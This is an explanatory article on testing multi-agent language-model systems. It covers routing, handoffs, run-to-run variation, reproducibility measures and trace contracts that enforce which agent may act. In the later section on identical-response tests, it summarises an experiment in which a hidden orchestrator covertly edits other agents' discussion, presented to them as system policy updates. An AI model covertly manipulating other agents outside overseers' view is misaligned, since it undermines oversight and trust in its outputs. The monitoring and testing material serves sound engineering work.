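# Testing multi-agent AI systems for correct orchestration and control rather than identical responses

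## Agents, orchestrators and why answers vary between runs

A multi-agent AI system divides one task among several agents, each a language model with its own job. Developers build such systems to answer customers, write and repair code, analyse data and process loan applications. These systems are harder to test than ordinary software because the same request can produce a different reply each time, and two differently worded replies may both be right. A reply can also look right even though the wrong agent handled the request or no agent made the change the customer asked for. Researchers have therefore begun to check which agent acted, with what permission, in what order, and how the work ended.

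### The parts of the system

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools, and it can take actions as well as write text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots and text classifiers as agents because their models do not control the workflow. A tool is a function, such as a database query or a refund, that the surrounding program runs when the model calls it.

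Some tools only read data, while others have side effects, which are changes outside the conversation, such as a payment, a sent message or a new row in a database. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) ranks actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they can do, with read-only queries at the low end and writes, software deployments and payments at the high end. An agent can correct a clumsy sentence in its next message, but a payment to the wrong account is harder to reverse.

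The orchestrator is the component that decides which agent acts next, with what information and authority. It may be a language model, ordinary code or a mixture. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, also make it responsible for the agents' shared memory and for turning a model's decision, expressed in language, into a concrete tool call. Its most visible task is routing, which means choosing which agent or service, if any, receives a request.

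Control can pass between agents in two ways. A manager agent can call specialists as if they were tools, collect their results and write the reply itself. In a handoff, one agent transfers the task, with its context and limits, to another agent, which then deals with the user directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* bases the choice between the two designs on which agent should be responsible for the final answer.

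The OpenAI Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". When the model calls that tool, the program switches agents. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent receives the entire earlier conversation unless the developer installs a filter. It does not receive the first agent's instructions. If a spending limit appears only in those instructions, the developer has to repeat it in the second agent's instructions or enforce it in code.

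### One request from start to finish

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, explain their testing method using a small airline help desk that comes with the OpenAI Agents SDK. The help desk has three agents. The triage agent receives the customer's message and has no tools except handoffs. The FAQ agent answers general questions about flights and can look up stored answers. The seat-booking agent changes seats with a seat-update tool. Neither specialist can use the other's tool, but both can hand the conversation back to triage.

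Suppose a passenger writes that she wants to move to seat 7A and gives her confirmation number. The program sends this message to the triage agent's model. The model calls the handoff tool for seat booking, and the program makes the seat-booking agent the current agent. The program then sends the conversation to that agent's model, which calls the seat-update tool with the confirmation number and the new seat. The tool returns a line confirming the change. The program adds the line to the conversation and calls the model again. The model returns a reply to the passenger without calling any tool, and the run ends.

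OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the same loop in general form. The program keeps calling the current agent's model, executing tool calls and switching agents until it gets a final answer with no tool work left. A run can also end because a tool fails or a guardrail (a check on what goes into or comes out of an agent) halts it. The Python library's version of *Running agents* adds a limit on the number of turns. The program raises an error when a run exceeds it, so two agents cannot pass a customer back and forth forever. If a run pauses for a person's approval, it should later resume from its saved state as the same run.

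The ordered record of all this is the trace: messages, routing choices, tool calls, results and how the run ended. Paduraru and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_1, s_1, \dots, s_T),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there and $o_{t+1}$ the observation that comes back, such as a tool's result or an error code. The state covers the shared memory, each agent's own context, the orchestrator's counters and budgets, and the outside world. A real monitoring system would keep only a filtered part of it, for instance identifiers and hashes in place of private text.

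The monitoring company AgentOps publishes a copy of the airline code as a tutorial, *Airline Customer Service Agent*. In this code, the handoff to the seat-booking agent triggers a short function that generates a random flight number and writes it into a record shared by all three agents. The seat-update tool stops with an error if that record holds no flight number. When a run ends, the passenger's next message goes to whichever agent acted last, without passing through triage again. The seat update in this demonstration changes only the shared record, whereas the same call in a working airline system would change a booking. The code also never checks that the confirmation number exists.

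### Where the variation comes from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a cycle:

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}.$$

In round $r$ the model receives input built from the current state $S_r$ and produces text $Y_r$. The program parses the text into an action $A_r$, the environment returns an observation $O_r$, and all of it goes into the next state. Differences between runs can arise at any of these steps.

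The best-known source of variation is sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Suppose a message is slightly ambiguous, and the triage model gives the seat-booking handoff a 95% probability and the FAQ handoff 5%. If the decoder samples from those probabilities, about one run in twenty goes to the FAQ agent, even though the code and the message are the same.

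Sampling is at least controllable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, so the same generator state, model weights, context, decoding procedure and numerical environment together always produce the same output. A developer can also set the temperature, which controls how likely the draw is to pick less probable tokens, to zero, and the decoder then always takes the most probable token.

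Even so, temperature zero does not guarantee the same text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining differences to arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, that order depends on which other requests share the batch. When two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that custom numerical routines can remove this effect. However, customers who rent a model through a provider's interface usually cannot control those routines, and the provider may install a new version of the model under the same name.

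The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. Seat 7A may be free at ten o'clock and taken a minute later, so the same lookup returns a different result. A slow database can cause a timeout in one run, so the program retries or uses a fallback that the other run never reaches. When agents write to shared memory at the same time, the order of the writes affects what the next agent reads. In the airline example, the flight number is random, so two flawless runs leave different records, and a second handoff to seat booking in the same conversation replaces the number.

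Fixing the random seed does not control any of these. Testers can hold them constant with database snapshots and recorded tool results, which helps reproduce a particular failure. But the deployed system will run with live data and a changing clock, so a test suite that only replays fixed conditions leaves most of the system's real behaviour untested.

### How one early difference spreads

Small differences between runs tend to arise early and then grow, because an agent works in a loop where every token and tool result becomes part of the input for whatever comes next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software problems, with ten runs for each combination of model, temperature and supporting program. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens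 and went on to use different strategies. This happened even at temperature zero, where one agent's success rate ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over its ten runs.

Those were single agents, which keep the same instructions and tools however far their runs diverge. In a multi-agent system, the early difference may be a routing choice, which changes the instructions and tools too. For example, a passenger writes, "I need more legroom. Can you move me?" In one run, triage hands her to the seat-booking agent, which asks for her confirmation number and the seat she wants, then makes the change.

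In another run, triage sends her to the FAQ agent, which cannot change seats. It calls the lookup tool with the question "Which seats have extra legroom?" The tool matches the keyword "seats" and returns facts about the cabin. The agent tells her that rows 5 to 8 are Economy Plus with extra legroom and that the exit rows are 4 and 16. The reply is polite, relevant and consistent with the airline's stored information, but her seat has not changed. When she answers "7A, please", her message goes to the FAQ agent again, because that agent acted last.

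The run might also have recovered if the FAQ agent had phrased its lookup as "Can I change my seat?" The tool's code looks for the plural "seats", so it would have found no match and returned an apology for not knowing. The FAQ agent's instructions are to transfer the customer back to triage when it cannot answer, and triage could then have chosen the right agent. A one-letter difference in an internal query, which the passenger never sees, can therefore affect whether she gets her seat.

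### Deciding what counts as correct

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour counts as correct. For a tax calculator, the oracle can be a stored number. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that correctness for agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may have many acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable can depend on the context and on who is asking.

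An exact-match test accepts a reply $y$ to the input $x$ only if it equals the stored reply $y^*$. A more suitable test accepts a run if its trace $\tau$ belongs to $A(x)$, the set of acceptable traces for that input. For the legroom request, $A(x)$ contains the direct route to seat booking, however the replies are worded. It arguably also contains the detour through the FAQ agent and back, which is slower but ends with the right agent making the right change. It does not contain the run that stopped after giving the facts about the cabin. This test assesses only one run, so a claim about the system also needs a probability, for example that $\Pr[\tau \in A(x)]$ is at least 0.99 under the conditions of use.

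Nobody can write out $A(x)$ in full, but a tester can write contracts, which are rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. Each contract applies to a step or a whole trace, and a program can check it. Checking contracts is a weaker test than checking membership in $A(x)$, because a run can follow every rule and still give the passenger a useless answer.

Output-level testing, which judges a system only by its final response, can reject good replies and accept bad ones. An exact-match test rejects a good reply if its wording differs from the expected answer, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) calls tests of agents' outputs "flaky by design", meaning that they pass and fail with no change in the program. A more lenient scorer, such as a second language model that grades the reply, accepts new wording but could also give the cabin facts a good grade, since nothing in them is false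 or off the subject.

One remedy is to inspect the state of the outside world after the run, as τ-bench, an agent benchmark cited by Huo and colleagues, does. This check would catch the legroom failure because the seat has not changed, but it would miss other faults. Suppose a programmer mistakenly gives the FAQ agent the seat-update tool, and a passenger who has already dealt with seat booking asks the FAQ agent for a second change. The shared record still holds a flight number, so the call succeeds. The seat and the reply are both correct, but an agent that should not be able to change bookings has changed one, and this is visible only in the trace. Kahani and Bagherzadeh similarly note that a workflow can finish its tasks without exercising some of its tools, prohibitions and handoffs.

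Commercial monitoring products already record traces, but Huo and colleagues observe that developers mostly read them while debugging and seldom turn what they find into automated tests.

Testers can check several properties this way, whatever words the agents use. Orchestration correctness means that a run follows the rules on who acts, in what order, with what authority and how the run ends. Routing correctness requires the legroom request to go to the seat-booking agent. Safe refusal requires that, if someone tries to change a stranger's booking, the run ends with the booking unchanged and the reason recorded. Under enforced control, code outside the model blocks the FAQ agent from updating a seat even if its model attempts the call. Containment requires the system to detect faults, such as a reservation database timeout, before an agent tells the passenger that her seat has changed.

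## Reproducibility: the same wording, the same decision or the same process

A system is reproducible if it does the same thing when it receives the same request again. In a multi-agent system, "the same thing" can mean the same text, decision or process. Text reproducibility means the words match exactly. Decision reproducibility means the outcome matches; for example, the system refuses a loan or moves a passenger to seat 7A both times. Process reproducibility means the same agents act in the same order and call the same tools.

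Two runs of a system can match in wording, decision or process without matching in the other two. Suppose an airline's refund system answers every claim with "Thank you. We will write to you within five days." One run approves the refund, and another passes the same claim to a member of staff. The wording is identical, but the decision and the process differ.

One legroom request may go straight to the seat-booking agent while another goes through the FAQ agent first. If both passengers are assigned seat 7A but the replies are worded differently, only the decision is the same, because the routes also differ in length.

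Two runs can follow the same process but differ in both decision and wording. Suppose a passenger asks for "a window seat near the front". In both runs, triage hands her to the seat-booking agent, which calls the seat-update tool once. One run books 7A and the other books 8A, so the replies name different seats.

A passenger mostly cares about the decision, but a financial institution that refuses a loan also has to explain why and show how it produced the decision, perhaps months later (Han, 2026, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*).

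### Financial decisions from one agent and from many

Han wrote 32 test cases, eight each on credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and portfolio rebalancing. Han ran each case through a single model call and through networks of up to 50 agents. In a network, three agents read the case and extract the facts, the market conditions and the relevant policy. Later agents read only earlier agents' reports and comment on matters such as risk and compliance. A final agent chooses one of two or three permitted actions, such as approve, refer or deny. Han held the tool results constant, so any difference between runs came from the models.

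Most runs used two small open models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), because Han could run them locally and control their settings. A commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, ran in only three of the configurations.

The decision measure is the share of repetitions that end in a case's most common verdict, averaged over the cases:

$$R_O = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\max_{\ell} n_{c,\ell}}{K}.$$

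Here $C$ is the set of cases, $K$ the number of repetitions and $n_{c,\ell}$ the number of runs of case $c$ that ended in action $\ell$. A case that ends in "deny" four times out of five scores 0.8. With two permitted actions, the measure cannot fall below 0.5, because the more common action always accounts for at least half the runs.

To compare the text, Han checked whether the complete records of two runs were identical. The process was harder to compare because two agents can express the same reasoning in different words, so Han used a simpler measurement as a proxy. At each stage of the network, a program extracted the numbers and permitted actions mentioned in the agent's output. A case passed only if these matched at every stage in every repetition.

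The results for the three-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Agents | Temperature | Usual verdict repeated | Pairs of runs with identical records | Cases passing the process check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not reported |
| 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.9375 | not reported |
| 1 | not set | 0.912 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 5 | not set | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | not set | 0.794 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect verdict scores and the zero process scores come from different conditions. At temperature zero, one agent and ten agents each repeated their usual verdict every time, and the full records nearly always matched too. Han left the temperature unset in the runs that produced the zero process scores, and the verdicts also varied in those runs.

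Some cases in those runs still had a stable decision but an unstable record. With ten agents, 11 of the 32 cases got the same verdict in all five repetitions, but none of those 11 passed the process check. All the larger networks also scored zero on that check with both small models, as did Claude Sonnet 5 with ten and with forty agents.

A zero on this check is weaker evidence than it looks, because a case fails if one agent mentions an extra, unimportant number. The check can also pass runs that differ in substance, because it ignores negation and does not track what a number refers to. For example, "approve" and "do not approve" both mention approval, and swapping an applicant's income with her debts leaves the set of numbers unchanged.

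Larger networks also have more stages that all have to match. If each of ten stages independently matched with a probability of 0.8, only about 11% of cases would pass. When Han ignored the numbers and compared only the actions mentioned, the single call's score rose to 0.562, but five agents still scored only 0.031 on the smaller model and zero on the larger one. The process probably did vary a good deal, but these scores don't show how much of the variation mattered.

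In a separate experiment with ten repetitions and default settings, the average verdict score fell from 0.903 with one agent to 0.747 with ten. The score rose for the money-laundering cases, because the ten-agent network escalated nearly all of them. Adding agents also changed the amount of text and the number of model calls in each run, so the number of agents may not have caused the fall. These figures come from 32 cases and small models, so they are better evidence that a system can have one of the three kinds of reproducibility without another than of how often this happens in a bank.

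### Repeated tool calls and correct results

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* measures the process more directly, by comparing tool calls. It tests single agents, so it doesn't cover handoffs. Each of six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. One task was to find an email from a company, look up a contact and schedule a meeting. The ten simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, and the temperature was 1.0, a common default.

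To compare two runs, a program lists the names of the tools in the order the agent called them. It then counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other, and calculates

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer list}}.$$

If one run searches the emails, looks up the contact and creates the event, and another skips the lookup, their tool lists differ by one edit. The longer list has three tools, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The study averages this similarity over all pairs of runs.

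A second score compares the arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool. At each step, it divides the number of field-and-value pairs that two calls share by the number of distinct pairs across both calls. Two calendar events with the same date and time but different titles share two of four distinct pairs, so they score 0.5.

Between runs, tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87, and arguments 0.69. Final replies were identical less than 5% of the time, even when the tool sequences were the same. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the similarity to 0.79 for tool sequences and 0.52 for arguments. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time.

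A run counted as correct if it used the required tools, passed suitable values to them and gave a complete answer. Overall, 77.1% of runs were correct. The figure was 90.2% for runs with highly consistent tool sequences (a similarity of at least 0.90) and 61.2% for runs with less consistent ones. The similarity of the values passed to the tools had no statistically significant relation to correctness.

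Consistent tool use correlates with correctness partly because of how runs are scored. When an agent leaves out a required tool in some runs, its tool sequence is less consistent, and those same runs count as wrong. The correlation was also modest, at 0.32, so a consistent sequence is at best a rough sign of reliability.

The study calls variation in arguments "benign", which may be true of these tasks but is risky to generalise. Its argument score gives a different email subject the same weight as a different recipient. In a payment system, two runs could call the same tools in the same order and send money to different accounts. A test for such a system should check the recipient and the amount separately and let the wording of the message vary.

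### The argument against identical-response tests

An identical-response test is the exact-match test from the previous section, applied to a whole reply. The argument against it has four premises:

1. Most requests have many acceptable replies.
2. A working system gives different replies on different runs.
3. The test therefore fails many runs in which nothing went wrong.
4. A reply that does match is weak evidence of a correct run, because it does not record which agent acted or what it changed.

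If these claims are true, identical wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct run, so testers should directly check the properties they care about.

Although many replies can be acceptable, some passages and values must match exactly. A law or contract may prescribe the exact words of a notice or warning, and then changing one word can be a fault. Having ordinary code insert the approved text is safer than having a model write it out each time, and a test can then compare that passage exactly. Account numbers, amounts and verdict labels also have one right value. Han's decision measure uses an exact match, but on a single word such as "deny" rather than the whole reply.

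Exact matching takes one line of code and needs neither a second model to grade the reply nor a list of rules, but somebody has to examine the failures. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 77.1% of runs were correct and fewer than 5% of replies matched. If a tester had stored the reply from one correct run of each task, roughly seven in ten later runs would have been correct but failed the test. Developers who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore failures, including real ones.

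Exact matching suits the ordinary code around the models. A tester can record a model's outputs and replay them to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's code should then make exactly the same tool calls, and any difference points to a change in the code.

The refund system with its fixed reply illustrates the fourth premise, that a matching reply is weak evidence of a correct run. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) offers experimental evidence for something similar. Fukui ran 365 sessions with groups of five agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a visible leader, some had no leader, and the rest had a hidden orchestrator that edited the discussion. The other agents received these edits as policy updates from the system.

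In one task, the agents discussed an ethical dilemma under pressure and could write both private notes and public messages. Fukui calculated a "dissociation" score from the share of private notes and counts of certain keywords. Among groups with detailed ethical instructions, this score was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden orchestrator than with a visible leader. In another task, groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that testing outputs alone would miss the internal differences.

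This evidence is limited. The internal score and the error score come from different tasks, so no single run showed both a normal output and an unusual process. The hidden orchestrator was told that the other members could not directly see its statements, which may be why it wrote more private notes. The error score was also too lenient, since it counted keywords and registered at least one hit on all 60 specifications with no planted errors. The experiment suggests that a crude output score can miss differences in what agents write during a run. It is still unknown whether those differences make a system more dangerous.

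### Making inference deterministic

The strongest challenge to the argument is technical. If engineers can make a model return identical text for identical input, the second premise is no longer true. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how to do this at temperature zero.

The obstacle is the rounding problem from the previous section, in which the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. Thinking Machines considers it incomplete to say, as is common, that the order of addition changes each time because a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gives exactly the same result every time, and a server that receives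 exactly the same set of requests returns the same output.

A user controls only one request in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request alone. When it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the program splits one sum among several cores and then adds their subtotals, which changes the rounding because the numbers are grouped differently.

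The remedy is to rewrite the routines that add numbers so that they use the same order whatever the batch size. This makes them somewhat slower, because they can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. Willison (2025) notes that the company released code for this and demonstrated it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. According to a thread on OpenAI's community forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the new routines produced the same completion on every run but increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42.

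A company can therefore get identical text if it runs its own model, accepts slower replies and keeps its equipment the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics processors, can change a model's responses. Setting the temperature to zero on a local machine may not be enough. In Han's tests of the eight-billion-parameter model at temperature zero, only 45% of pairs of ten-agent runs had identical records, although 91% agreed on the verdict.

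Companies that rent a model have less control. Han ran a date-stamped version of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, and one of its 320 verdicts differed from the usual one for its case. Claude Opus 5 rejected requests that set the temperature to zero. At its default settings, one of 960 verdicts differed, turning a clear credit approval into a referral. One deviation is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a hosted model may not always return the same verdict for the same case.

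Developers can also make the orchestration predictable and let the text vary. In *ORCH*, Zhou and Chan (2026) describe an orchestrator for multiple-choice questions that uses fixed rules to divide a question, assign agents and merge their answers. The agents may still phrase their analyses differently. An optional setting chooses agents by their past accuracy, speed and cost. The same question can then go to different agents in different weeks even though the rule has not changed, so a tester checking the system needs the performance figures the orchestrator had at the time.

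### Repeatable and still wrong

A system can repeat a decision perfectly and still be wrong. Han tested this on 32 real applications for home-equity credit. With one agent, the three-billion-parameter model and temperature zero, all the records were identical from run to run. But the system approved every application, including 12 that Han's reference model, a simple statistical model fitted to past credit data, had denied. The reference model may have been wrong about some of them, but a lender cannot use a system that gives every applicant the same answer.

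The invented cases had a similar problem. At temperature zero, a single agent and a group of ten each gave the same verdicts on every run, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. If each case has one right answer, at least 16 of the two setups' 64 repeatable verdicts were wrong.

Agreement between runs can improve because a system has stopped distinguishing between cases. When Han left the temperature unset and increased the network from five to forty agents, the verdict score rose from 0.750 to 0.875. But at forty agents the network was escalating all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent had cleared. A tester who measures only agreement between runs would mistake this for progress. The test set needs cases with different right answers to reveal the problem.

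A deterministic system can also change its decisions when its developer updates it. Han fitted the reference model to 5,808 records and then again to a larger set of 7,745. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and each always gave the same answer for the same application, but they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 new applications. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, just below the threshold of 0.55, so a denial became a referral. An auditor who has only the new version cannot reproduce the original denial. Language models also change between releases. Four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days received the same 32 invented cases. The first two gave the same usual verdict on every case, but the third differed from them on three.

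Finally, determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and customers rarely use the exact words of a test. The airline's lookup tool is deterministic, yet one missing letter in a query can change its result. Language models can also be sensitive to small changes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* summarises work by Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found large swings in model performance after superficial changes to the format of a prompt. If a tester stores one reply to "I need more legroom. Can you move me?", a deterministic system will match it every time, but this doesn't show how the system would handle "My knees are touching the seat in front. Is there anywhere else I could sit?" A better test sends both messages and requires the seat-booking agent to handle both, however it words its replies.

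## Orchestration correctness: rules that every run must satisfy

To be orchestrated correctly, a run must satisfy every contract that applies to it. For example, a contract might require the seat-booking agent to handle a legroom request, however the passenger words it. To test this, a developer needs a trace, contracts precise enough for a program to check, and a rule that turns the results into a pass or a fail.

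Paduraru and colleagues define all of these in their trace framework. They report no empirical study, so their work explains how to define orchestration correctness but doesn't show that checking it finds more faults than other tests do.

### Step contracts and trace contracts

In the framework, a monitoring program writes a record of every step:

$$r_t = \langle t,\ i_t,\ \mathrm{role}(i_t),\ \hat{s}_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1},\ \mathrm{prov}_t,\ \mathcal{I}^{\text{step}}_t,\ \mathrm{verdict}_t \rangle.$$

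The record holds the step number $t$, the acting agent $i_t$ and its role, a filtered copy of the system's state $\hat{s}_t$, the action $a_t$ and the result $o_{t+1}$. The provenance field, $\mathrm{prov}_t$, links items in the trace, such as a claim in a reply and the tool result that supports it. The last two fields list the contracts the program checked at this step and what it found.

A step contract is a yes-or-no test on one record:

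$$I^{\text{step}}_k(r_t) \in \{0,1\},$$

where 1 means kept and 0 means broken. "Only the seat-booking agent may call the seat-update tool" is a step contract, because the record of a tool call names both the agent and the tool. The type of action determines which step contracts apply. A tool call triggers permission checks, a write to shared memory triggers a check for unsafe content, and a final reply triggers checks for unsupported claims and personal data.

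A trace contract is a yes-or-no test on the whole trace, or on the part recorded so far:

$$I^{\text{trace}}_k(\tau) \in \{0,1\}.$$

To check a rule about order, a program usually has to read the trace of the run. Suppose a verifier must check every payment within the five steps before it. The record of the payment may look the same whether or not the check took place, so the program has to look for the check in those earlier steps. It can report a missing check as soon as the payment happens, but it can only test a rule such as "every run ends with a reply or a recorded refusal" once the run is over.

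A run fails if it breaks at least one trace contract:

$$\mathrm{Fail}(\tau) = \mathbb{I}\{\exists k : I^{\text{trace}}_k(\tau) = 0\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A run must satisfy every trace contract to pass, so a run that satisfies 19 of its 20 contracts fails just like one that breaks all 20.

This formula leaves out step contracts. When a run breaks one, the program records which one, how severe the breach was and how the system responded, but the run doesn't automatically fail. A tester who wants every forbidden tool call to fail the run has to add a trace contract, such as "no step in this run broke a permission rule".

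For each failed run, the program also reports $t^*$, the first step that broke any contract, and the agent that acted there. Over many runs, these reports can show whether failures tend to start with early planning and handoffs or with later tool calls. But $t^*$ may come after the original mistake. If triage misunderstands a request at step 2 but makes a permitted handoff, the first broken contract may not appear until another agent acts on the misunderstanding at step 6.

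### Detecting a run that makes no progress

Two agents can hand a passenger back and forth without breaking a rule at any single step. A limit on the number of turns eventually stops them, but Paduraru and colleagues propose a way to notice the loop earlier. The tester defines a progress measure $\Phi$, a number that estimates how much work remains. Their example is

$$\Phi(s_t) = \text{unresolved subtasks} + \text{pending approvals} + \text{active retries}.$$

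The program reports a loop or deadlock if the run has not ended and $\Phi$ has not fallen at any step in a window of length $w$:

$$\forall t \in [k, k+w]:\ \Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge \Phi(s_t)\ \wedge\ \neg\mathrm{Term}(\tau).$$

$\mathrm{Term}(\tau)$ is true if the run ends within its step limit. A completed task, a safe abort and an explicit report of failure all count as endings.

Suppose a passenger asks for a new seat and also wants to know the baggage allowance. She has two unresolved subtasks, so $\Phi = 2$. If triage and the FAQ agent keep handing her to each other without resolving either subtask, $\Phi$ stays at 2. With $w = 5$, the program raises the alarm after six steps without a fall in $\Phi$.

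The alarm depends on a good choice of $\Phi$. If the agents open and close a needless subtask each time around the loop, $\Phi$ alternates between 2 and 3. It falls every second step, so the program never raises the alarm, even though the passenger is no closer to an answer. A tester can catch this loop by requiring $\Phi$ to reach a new lowest value within each window. The program may also raise a false alarm while a run waits for a person to approve a payment, so it should not count steps spent waiting.

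### Four runs of the airline help desk

In their specification of the airline help desk, Kahani and Bagherzadeh explicitly forbid each agent from using any tool that isn't its own, which gives four forbidden agent-tool pairs.

Consider a working version of this help desk that loads the flight number from the passenger's booking at the start of the conversation. The tester writes four contracts:

1. No agent calls a tool that the specification forbids it to use.
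2. Every seat update comes after a message in which the passenger gave a confirmation number.
3. A request for one seat change leads to at most one seat update.
4. The run ends within ten turns, with a reply or a recorded refusal.

A passenger writes, "Please move me from 12C to 7A. My confirmation number is K4T9QX." Here are four ways the run could go.

- **Short reply.** Triage hands her to the seat-booking agent, which calls the seat-update tool with K4T9QX and 7A. It replies, "Done. You're in 7A."
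- **Long reply.** The same agents make the same calls. The reply is, "I've moved you from 12C to 7A. Is there anything else I can help you with today?"
- **Forbidden tool.** A programmer has mistakenly given triage the seat-update tool. Triage moves the passenger to 7A itself and replies, "Done. You're in 7A."
- **Wrong seat.** Triage hands her to the seat-booking agent, which calls the seat-update tool with K4T9QX and 17A. It replies, "Done. You're in 17A."

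The short-reply and long-reply runs both pass. They have different wording, but no contract mentions wording.

The forbidden-tool run gives the passenger what she wanted, and its reply matches the short one word for word. But it breaks the first contract at $t^*$, the step where triage called the tool. The mistake did no harm here, but triage reads every new customer's message, so any of those messages could lead directly to a changed booking. Triage also lacks the seat-booking agent's instructions, which include asking for the confirmation number.

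The wrong-seat run satisfies all four contracts even though it leaves the passenger in the wrong seat. The right agent used the right tool once, after the passenger had given her confirmation number, and the run ended promptly.

Paduraru and colleagues call the forbidden-tool run a contract failure and the wrong-seat run a task failure. They recommend reporting the two rates separately because contract failures concern safety and control, while task failures concern usefulness. The failures also need different fixes, since removing a permission can fix the forbidden-tool run but would not help an agent that misreads seat numbers.

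The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends on which contracts the tester writes. The tester could add a fifth, that the seat in the tool call must match the seat in the request, and the wrong-seat run would be a contract failure. A program can easily check this when the passenger names seat 7A. If she asks for "a window seat near the front", the program needs a seat map and a definition of "near". If she asks for "somewhere quieter", a program probably can't check whether the new seat is right, and the tester needs a person or a second model to judge.

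### Three ways to judge a run

A test oracle for a run can check contracts, compare the run with a reference path (a stored list of the steps a correct run took), or look only at the final state of the outside world. The table applies all three to the airline runs. It also includes the legroom request that went first to the FAQ agent, then back through triage to seat booking.

| Run | Matches the reference path? | Keeps the contracts? | Final state correct? |
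|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden tool | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong seat | Only if the comparison ignores the seat number | Yes | No |
| Detour through the FAQ agent | No | Yes | Yes |

*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these oracles on a large scale. Its benchmark contains 650 business procedures taken from Workato, an automation company that employs several of the researchers. Each procedure has several variants with different inputs and conditions, 3,220 in total. A single model orchestrates software tools such as Slack and Salesforce, so the benchmark measures which tools ran and in what order, but not which of several agents called them.

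To create the reference paths, Liu and colleagues ran each original workflow and recorded its tool calls. They then compared every model's run with the recording and gave it a trace score, which is the average of five yes-or-no checks:

- **Tool selection:** the run called the same tools the same number of times.
- **Tool order:** the sequence of tool names was identical.
- **Tool execution:** the run passed the two checks above, and no call failed unexpectedly.
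- **Required arguments:** the necessary values passed to the tools were correct.
- **Control path:** the run followed the right branches, handled errors as prescribed and ended properly.

A separate side-effect score is 1 if the run made all the required changes and no unwanted ones, and 0 otherwise. The main result averages the two:

$$\text{orchestration score} = \frac{\text{trace score} + \text{side-effect score}}{2}.$$

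The best-scoring model, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, had an orchestration score of 68.41% when it chose its tools one step at a time. Its side-effect score was 74.57%, which implies a trace score of 62.25%, about 12 percentage points lower. A run can add to that gap only if it reached the right final state but failed part of the trace check. Because a run's two scores can differ by at most 1, at least 12% of runs must have ended in the right state without fully matching the reference path.

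These runs could be harmless alternatives or breaches of procedure, and the averages don't separate them. Liu and colleagues defend the trace score by pointing out that business procedures often prescribe the steps as well as the result. An employee may need to get approval before making a payment, or check for duplicates before creating a customer record. If she makes the payment first and gets approval afterwards, the final state may be the same, but she has broken the rule and an auditor would object. The test is also fair in that the model's task description includes the procedure's ordering rules.

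Many developers would object that tests requiring a reference path also fail good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes checking for a specific sequence of tool calls as "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not expect. Anthropic recommends usually grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex coding tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

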